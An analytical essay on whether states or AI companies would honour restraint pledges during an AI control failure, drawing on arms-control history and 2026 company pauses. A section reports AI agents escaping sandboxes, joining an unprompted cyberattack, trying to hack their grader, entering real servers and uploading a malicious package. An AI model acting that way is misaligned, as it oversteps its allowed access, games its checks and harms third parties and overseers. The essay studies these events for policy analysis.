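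A study from the Institute for National Strategic Studies suggests that China deliberately tolerates some danger. If American crews fear a collision, Washington may stop sending them so close to the Chinese coast, and a rule that made the flights safer would remove that pressure. China also could not fly equivalent missions off the American coast when the study appeared, so it had less to gain from rules that protected both sides. The institute expected some of these conditions to change within 10 to 15 years as the Chinese navy grew.

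An AI control failure may be different because China could be the country that needs the protection, and a runaway system could threaten both China and the United States. China also accepts some arrangements of this kind. Pacific Forum notes that China exchanges missile launch notifications with Russia. But if Beijing thought fear of an accident was slowing American AI development, it might not want to reduce that fear. Some officials in Washington could reason the same way about China.

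Pedrozo opposed an incidents agreement with China partly because it would cover only the navies. From 2005 to 2009, most of the harassment came from Chinese civilian agencies, and fishing boats and cargo ships also took part. An AI pledge that bound only governments would have the same weakness.

### What the promises covered

The table compares the texts with the four kinds of exploitation that a restraint pledge would forbid. It covers only specific clauses, not general law such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

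| Text | Attack | Theft | Overtaking | Extracting concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 Accidents Agreement | Only a duty to avoid being misread | No | No | No |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Bans simulated attacks and dangerous manoeuvres at all times | No | No | No |
| 1986 notification convention | No | No | No | No |
| 1986 assistance convention | No | Helpers may use secrets only to help | No | No |
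| 2015 cyber norms | Protect response teams and critical infrastructure | No | No | No |

None of these texts deals with one state overtaking the other, perhaps because a reactor accident or a collision at sea rarely stops a superpower's whole weapons programme and so gives its rival no sudden chance to pull ahead. In AI, the shutdown itself creates that chance. The closest AI equivalent to these agreements so far is the incident channel of September 2026, which has no enforcement or verification (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

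States mostly kept the promises in the first two rows, but governments tend to sign agreements they expect to keep easily. In the terms of the earlier inequality, *g*, the gain from exploitation, was small in these cases, and the shared danger was nuclear war. The Americans left submarines, where the rules would have been a greater burden, out of the 1972 agreement. This record does not show that a state would keep a promise that required a larger sacrifice, such as giving up several months' lead in AI.

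It is also harder to tell when restraint has worked than when it has failed, because a breach produces protests, photographs and sometimes wreckage. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, and Pedrozo gives the Incidents at Sea Agreement part of the credit for the absence of serious incidents. But both navies also had an obvious reason to avoid a war with each other, and the absence of incidents does not show whether that or the agreement mattered more.

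Internal records can distinguish between the two explanations if they show that officials rejected an option because of a promise. The Pentagon's 1980 debate is an example, since the lawyer's argument rested on what the agreement required, but the officials were only deciding whether to attend a meeting. The most useful record for predicting whether a state would refrain from overtaking a rival in trouble would show a government considering a large advantage it had promised not to take, then deciding to keep its promise. None of the agreements here has produced such a record.

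## Past promises to give up an advantage

Promises not to test a weapon, develop one or steal a rival's technology can require a government to give up much more than promises to report accidents do, so they are a better guide to whether a state would refrain from overtaking a rival in trouble. The United States, the Soviet Union and China have all made such promises, with mixed results.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

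The moratorium rested on separate announcements, not a treaty. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons. That summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to discuss monitoring. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003), but nobody ever built them. On 22 August, Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, provided that the Soviet Union did not resume its own (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958).

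Nikita Khrushchev agreed to begin talks on 31 October but did not agree to a moratorium, according to the foreword of Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). The Soviet Union resumed testing in September and continued until 3 November. On 7 November, after the Soviet tests had stopped, Eisenhower said that they freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958).

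In August 1959, the Soviet government pledged not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported. That December, Eisenhower let the American promise lapse. He said in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was free to test but would announce any tests in advance. France, which was outside the arrangement, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, so Moscow could argue that a Western power had already resumed. Very little then bound either superpower, but their pause in open nuclear testing lasted almost 34 months in all.

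Fear of blame seems to have been one reason. American analysts expected most people abroad to think that new US tests would restart the arms race, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from early 1961. Soviet leaders may have been waiting for the Americans to take that blame. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret US estimate that the State Department later published, suggests that they expected the United States to resume first and went ahead when it did not. It also lists two other motives, military pressure to test new warheads and missile defences and a wish to frighten the West during the Berlin crisis. These were American guesses, but the dates fit. Khrushchev announced his decision at a Kremlin meeting in July 1961, where the weapons designer Andrei Sakharov was the only person to object openly, according to the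 American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*.

Soviet crews had been preparing the test sites for many months while diplomats negotiated in Geneva. From 1 September they set off 45 explosions in 65 days. The United States had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. It carried out an underground test within about two weeks, but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Some of that delay was political, because John F. Kennedy did not approve the atmospheric tests until March.

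The delay was not decisive. In a speech that month, printed in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the autumn tests had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but that another Soviet series could do so if the West made no further progress. He refused to offer another moratorium without inspections. He argued that the United States could not simply stay ready to test, because good scientists will not keep working on an experiment that may never happen. At Los Alamos, one of the two American weapons laboratories, many of the testing experts had moved to other work in less than a year.

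A restraint pledge could fail in the same way if it forbade State A to start large training runs but let it prepare for them. A could assemble the chips, data and staff while State B was shut down, then race ahead as soon as it found an excuse. By early 1962, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, Kennedy wanted inspectors to look for preparations for nuclear tests as well as the tests themselves. Preparations for training are harder to forbid, because companies also need the chips to serve their customers.

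### Safety work during the moratorium

The United States also did some nuclear work in secret. In 1959, scientists at Los Alamos realised that several weapons might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosives. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how the laboratory investigated this by compressing nuclear material with conventional explosives, starting with far too little material for a nuclear explosion and adding small amounts from one experiment to the next. Eisenhower approved the work on the understanding that it was "not a nuclear weapon test". Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments, and the most powerful released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

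The work made some weapons much safer. When a bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off without a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the chance of a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times greater without the changes the experiments led to. But the work also kept some design and measurement skills in use, which helped when full testing resumed.

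Eisenhower had said publicly that laboratory experiments would continue, but he had not said what they were. If Soviet spies had discovered them, Moscow could reasonably have suspected a breach. AI developers would face the same difficulty during a pause, because some research that makes models safer also makes them more capable. States should write a list of permitted safety work into the pledge before an emergency, when neither side knows which of them will benefit.

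### What replaced it

The talks did not produce a ban on all tests, mainly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. American negotiators once wanted 20 inspections a year and later considered as few as five, while Khrushchev offered two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The same fear of exposure has blocked other arms agreements.

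In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each could largely monitor from outside the others' territory. None of them has tested in those places since. The treaty also restricted them less than a full ban would have, because they could and did keep testing underground. So it is hard to say whether it lasted because a breach would have been visible or because the parties had little reason to commit one.

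### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it while building up the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership decided to cheat at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed.

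The breach was attractive partly because the United States had already disarmed. Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the country destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. New methods in molecular genetics also meant it might be possible to create germs that could resist antibiotics and get past vaccines. A small group of senior scientists, officers and military industry officials, whose careers depended on the Soviet programme, kept it going.

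The treaty made cheating easy to hide. Britain's draft had banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A laboratory studying a dangerous microbe could therefore claim to be working on a vaccine, and nobody had the right to check. Many of the Soviet programme's 40 to 50 facilities belonged to the agriculture and health ministries or to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight of the programme's plants were built to stand by until war threatened. Together they could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order, so the Soviet Union didn't need a huge stockpile that spies might find.

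The secrecy also led Soviet officials to hide the cause of an accident. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, because an honest report would have exposed the whole programme. A state that loses control of an AI system it has promised not to build would have the same reason to hide the failure, and a rival's promise of restraint would do little to persuade it to report it. A pledge would also have to protect that state from punishment for the forbidden work, not only from rivals exploiting the failure.

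Soviet officials' beliefs about the United States are less clear. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's decision, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Senior officials in Washington learned of the deception in early 1971 and had stopped it by mid-year.

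The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history, wrote that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the false reports changed the amount of anthrax work but not the decision to have a germ warfare programme. The Central Committee papers Leitenberg has seen do not mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about 1971. In any case, a state that exaggerates its secret AI work to impress a rival gives that rival a reason, or at least an excuse, to break its own promise.

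Western governments confirmed the scale of the programme only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. The programme continued, and between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders and officials asked Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992 and agreed to let foreigners visit the military sites, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on access until they collapsed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. The civilian sites opened up in return for American and European money to convert them to peaceful work.

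### The promise to stop stealing trade secrets

The 2015 understanding between the United States and China is the closest precedent for a ban on theft in a restraint pledge. On 25 September that year, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help others do so. They did not agree to stop spying for political or military purposes.

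The best-known figures come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, examined 262 break-ins between early 2013 and May 2016 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of these, 182 were on American networks. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the numbers for three of the months:

| Month | Break-ins | Timing |
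|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 | A month before the US charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies |
| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before the promise |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Eight months after the promise |

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the decline at 90% in two years and reported that China appeared to be keeping its word. But FireEye cautioned that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and attributed it to several causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and stopping officials from using state resources for their own purposes. Security companies had exposed Chinese hacking groups. The United States had brought criminal charges and was threatening sanctions. John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, also emphasised the 2014 charges, according to MIT Technology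 Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

These explanations are plausible, but FireEye may have given the promise too little credit. Break-ins fell by a little over 40% in the 15 months before July 2015, and by almost 90% in the ten months after that. The second period includes both the promise and the reports in late August that Obama was preparing sanctions. FireEye noticed a drop just before Xi's visit to Washington, which suggests the threat was already having an effect. The effects of the promise and the threat are hard to separate because China probably made the promise partly to avoid the sanctions.

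The hackers could also have become better at hiding, or moved elsewhere. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* describes a surge of activity against Russian government agencies and technology firms, and against targets in India, Japan and South Korea. FireEye saw only part of the world's networks, but it had no commercial reason to exaggerate a decline that hurt its business. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company cut its annual revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its customers' emergencies had become smaller and shorter.

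Even when FireEye saw a break-in, it could not prove a breach of the promise. After September 2015, it watched 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. The files could have helped either China's armed forces or its businesses. To prove commercial theft, investigators would have had to trace them to a Chinese company that used them. A FireEye analyst told Fortune, in *China's Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016), that the firm could see only one part of that process.

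The restraint did not last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the understanding allowed. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets from companies around the world in a campaign that had continued into 2018, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. The two countries were by then in a trade war. The United States had already imposed economic penalties rather than holding them back as a threat, so China had less to lose by resuming the theft.

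A ban on theft during a control failure would have some of the same weaknesses. State A could call its break-in ordinary intelligence work, and the evidence of what it did with a stolen model would be inside its laboratories. A ban on all new intrusions would avoid part of this problem, because State B would not have to prove what State A intended.

### Whether rivals match each other

All three cases concern particular promises. A more general question is whether rival states respond to each other as the term "arms race" implies. If they do, restraint by one should lead to restraint by the other.

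The standard model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began working on it while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, they change over time according to

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

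*k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. *a* and *b* measure fatigue, the drag that a country's own arms spending puts on further growth. *g* and *h* are grievances, which push a country to arm even if its rival has nothing. (*g* here is not the gain from exploitation.) The arms levels settle down if

*ab* > *kl*

which means that fatigue outweighs reaction. If *kl* is larger, each side's increases provoke still larger ones, and both levels grow without limit.

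Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 0.5, so *ab* is 0.25, that both grievances are 10, and that time is in years.

| A's reaction, *k* | B's reaction, *l* | *kl* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | Both settle at 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Both grow without limit |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | A settles at 85 and B at 54 |

In the second row, two countries each start at 50 and reach about 308 after ten years. If they halved their grievances, they would still reach 222, because grievances affect the speed of the race but not whether it ends. Weaker reactions can end it. The last row shows that one country can do this alone if it is willing to end up well behind.

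Richardson thought the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the military spending of the two alliances before the First World War, which grew roughly as the equations predict for an unstable race. But spending can also grow that way for domestic reasons, such as pressure from arms manufacturers, or because both sides fear a third country.

Most later tests have given Richardson's model little support. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races and found that, in most of them, each side's spending was independent of the other's. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found a long-run link between the two countries' spending, but not the kind that Richardson's model implies. India and Pakistan fitted the model better from 1962 to 1997,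 but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both tested nuclear weapons. Smith concludes that there is only limited evidence of a stable relationship, and warns that the results depend heavily on how researchers measure arms and set up the equations.

These tests concern military budgets, which change slowly and respond to elections, recessions and local jobs. AI companies can change their safety practices much faster. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a safety race is only two states reacting to each other. If much of the pressure to hurry comes from within each country, a mutual pledge would reduce it less than Richardson's model suggests. A state also should not assume that its rival will copy its restraint, even though players in the AI race experiment tended to match their opponent's last move.

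### How often states keep their agreements

Coe and Vaynman consider arms control agreements between rivals very rare in history. States appear to keep most of the agreements they make, but the overall rate is weak evidence of whether they keep promises that require a sacrifice.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, about 185 states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is about 3% of the states that made the promise, but most of the others never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by signing. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for states choosing whether to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear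 weapons.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the more general objection in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. Average compliance can therefore be misleading. Suppose states make 90 easy promises and keep 99% of them, and make 10 hard ones and keep 40%. They keep 93% overall, but a government that relied on that figure to judge a rival's promise not to overtake it would be badly mistaken.

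### What separated the promises that lasted

Some promises to give up substantial military advantages have lasted for years. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. The great powers scrapped warships under the naval treaty of 1922, which limited their fleets until Japan left at the end of 1936. The table compares these agreements with the others.

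| Promise | Could the other side see a breach? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1922 | Mostly | About 14 years |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Large tests yes, preparations not reliably | Almost 3 years |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes | Still holds |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | No | The Soviet Union never kept it |
| Missile ban, 1987 | Yes, with inspectors | About 20 years, by the American account |
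| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly | Perhaps two years |

Promises lasted longest when the other side could see a breach. The Soviet Union ended the test moratorium despite this visibility, but the United States knew at once and could respond before it had lost much. It also helped when the other side still had a penalty in reserve, as in 2015. Promises fared badly when a small group with its own interest in a breach controlled the forbidden work, as in the Soviet biological programme.

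This history is fairly encouraging about whether a restraint pledge could prevent open attacks, but discouraging about theft. Overtaking falls in between, because A's largest data centres are visible but its preparations and research are not. It also helps that an emergency would be short. Even the weak moratorium of 1958 lasted longer than any plausible shutdown of an AI system, although both sides had stopped nuclear testing and neither was facing an emergency.

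Six cases are too few to establish which condition mattered. Four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, most of which have no example here. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, states accept inspections when they already expect to comply, so inspections may partly be a sign of good intentions rather than the reason a promise held.

The cases are also a biased selection, because they are famous for ending dramatically or leading to long-lasting treaties. A pledge that was secretly broken would count as a success if nobody discovered the breach. The Soviet Union's pledge on biological weapons might have counted as one if the laboratory director had not defected in 1989.

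## How AI companies' safety pledges fared under competition

No government has yet publicly had to decide whether to overtake a rival that has shut down its AI systems, but AI companies have. In 2026, after their models got out of tests and into other people's computers, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work, while their competitors were free to continue.

### The incidents of July 2026

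In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). Nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic's chief executive writes that they also tried to hack the program that graded their work (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to stop it. The next day it said publicly that its models were responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

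The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests and at first disclosed three incidents. An outside testing partner had misconfigured its network, and Claude models used the opening to scan public internet addresses and enter real servers. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

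OpenAI paused "some aspects" of training for two weeks from late July, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic halted non-essential training, froze the settings of some training environments and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work. Both companies had largely resumed training by September, after strengthening their internal safeguards.

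OpenAI soon paused again after an agent working on a search task got around its network restrictions on 20 September and sent queries to a public chatbot. An automated monitor flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert within another three. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models and abandoned the run that had produced the agent, while customers continued to use ChatGPT as normal. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The July attack was closer to a control failure than this episode, which OpenAI's staff caught within minutes.

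No major competitor is publicly known to have stopped because OpenAI had. Anthropic's summer halt followed its own incidents. Amodei wrote that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, but added that pacing does not mean halting training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

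There is also no public sign that a competitor attacked OpenAI during its pauses, stole from it or demanded concessions. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. The main penalties for disclosure came from governments. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. OpenAI still acknowledged dozens more incidents afterward, so fear of losing ground did not keep it silent. It may have expected others to find out anyway. Transluce, an independent research firm, reported evidence that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend as the September escape.

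### How companies differ from states

The lack of attacks and thefts between companies is weak evidence of what a state would do. A court could punish a company for breaking into a competitor's servers during an emergency, but no court could punish the United States or China for doing the same. Overtaking a competitor is a better comparison, because a company can do it legally just by continuing to work.

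Some kinds of restraint are easier for companies to arrange than for states. Their employees know one another, change jobs within the industry and can sign the same open letter. Companies can also watch each other's products from week to week. But competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop those products, an obstacle two governments would not face in signing a restraint pledge. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

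Governments may also see more at stake than companies do. A company that falls behind loses customers and perhaps its independence, but its managers and staff can find other work. A government may believe that falling behind in AI would leave the whole country at a rival's mercy. If companies won't wait for one another when money is at stake, states seem even less likely to wait when they think their security is at risk. But a government is responsible for the safety of its whole population, so it has more reason than a company to consider the harm a disaster would do to the public.

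### Written pledges and their escape clauses

AI companies had promised to stop in some circumstances long before July 2026. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. In *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, Sloan (2024) pointed out that the agreement had no legal force, defined no thresholds and did not bind companies that had stayed away. The signatories were to set the thresholds themselves before the next summit, in France in early 2025, so a company could avoid having to stop by setting its threshold high.

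The Seoul promise made no exception for competition, but several companies' own policies do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

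Counting only the danger that OpenAI would add follows the same reasoning as using Δ*p* in the earlier inequality for states, and it can mislead when many companies do it. If ten companies each add half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can call its own contribution small, although together they add about five points. The rule about staying ahead of the other developer on safety sets a floor, but the least careful company determines how low it is. On an invented safety scale from 0 to 10, a company at 8 could drop to 5 if a competitor released a dangerous system at 4.

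The clause could also discourage recklessness. In Han and colleagues' commitment model, conditional promises removed much of the advantage of open risk-taking. A company might likewise keep its safeguards if it expected OpenAI to match any cut, cancelling the benefit. But OpenAI says only that it may respond, and a competitor that cares little about safety might welcome the excuse. Unlike retaliation in a trade dispute, matching also exposes the public to a second dangerous system.

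Google set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed more. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

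In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic dropped the promise to stop even if its competitors did not. It separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers pause while careless ones continue. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

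This is the clearest case of competition weakening a pledge, since the company itself gave competition as a reason. But nine months later, Anthropic announced a delay that no competitor had agreed to share, even though it had no written promise to stop alone. A company's written policy is therefore an imperfect guide to its conduct, which may be more or less cautious than the policy requires.

### The calls for pacing

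In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. The letter urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and the Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic calling for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Neither company adopted a formal pause as a result.

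Amodei's September essay divided pacing AI development into three steps. In the first, outside evaluators work inside each AI company with roughly an employee's access. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Amodei calls these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed only to this step. The other two steps depend on other parties: companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and then democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments.

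Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Karpf was less impressed, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that everyone observes helps preserve the leader's position. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a clear lead does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. A leader's call for restraint is therefore weaker evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices than the same call from a company in third place.

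On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. In the announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models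 to projects such as alignment.

Anthropic added a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legally requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

### How much time the delays buy

Forecasters estimated the effects within days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods assume the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

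| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
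| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Two to three days is only about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the January run can use what its researchers learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new AI model, although researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

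Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate today's models from extremely dangerous ones, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days at most. In his September essay, Amodei had written of the benefits of gaining "even an extra year or two". Even a 60-day rule would gain only 126 days, about a third of a year.

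The two sets of estimates are not independent because they come from versions of one model, and nobody has been able to test that model's assumptions about self-improving AI. Still, they show why the length of a pause can be a poor measure of restraint. A restraint pledge between states would have the same problem. State A could promise not to start a large training run while State B was shut down, keep that promise for six weeks and lose only a few days of progress, provided its researchers carried on with smaller experiments.

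Even if the effect on capabilities is small, the commercial cost may be larger if Anthropic's next product reaches customers six weeks later. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though share prices move for many reasons.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the delay was a sacrifice. One asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and be about to use its chips for the later stages of training. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee could expose it. A third said the staff transfers were a real sacrifice, but noted that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could slow down without losing much of its lead over OpenAI.

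### A shared limit and a shared measure

OpenAI made its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind.

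OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability *p* that it gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next. Then

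perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives every correct word a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Companies could agree, for example, that none of them will train a model with a perplexity below 5 on a chosen set of texts until it has demonstrated certain safeguards.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores. On 4 December, Anthropic shared relative measures of perplexity for its own models, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*. If a limit capped only perplexity, companies could still improve a model through reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

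The proposal also lacks most of the terms that would make it binding. Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In Han's model of promises, an agreement restrained cheaters only when someone was ready to punish them.

### Whether rivals matched each other

The day after Anthropic announced its delay, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would slow down. No competitor is publicly known to have announced a matching delay by 5 December. Less than a week is a short time for a large company to change its training plans, but competitors had also carried on during OpenAI's September pause.

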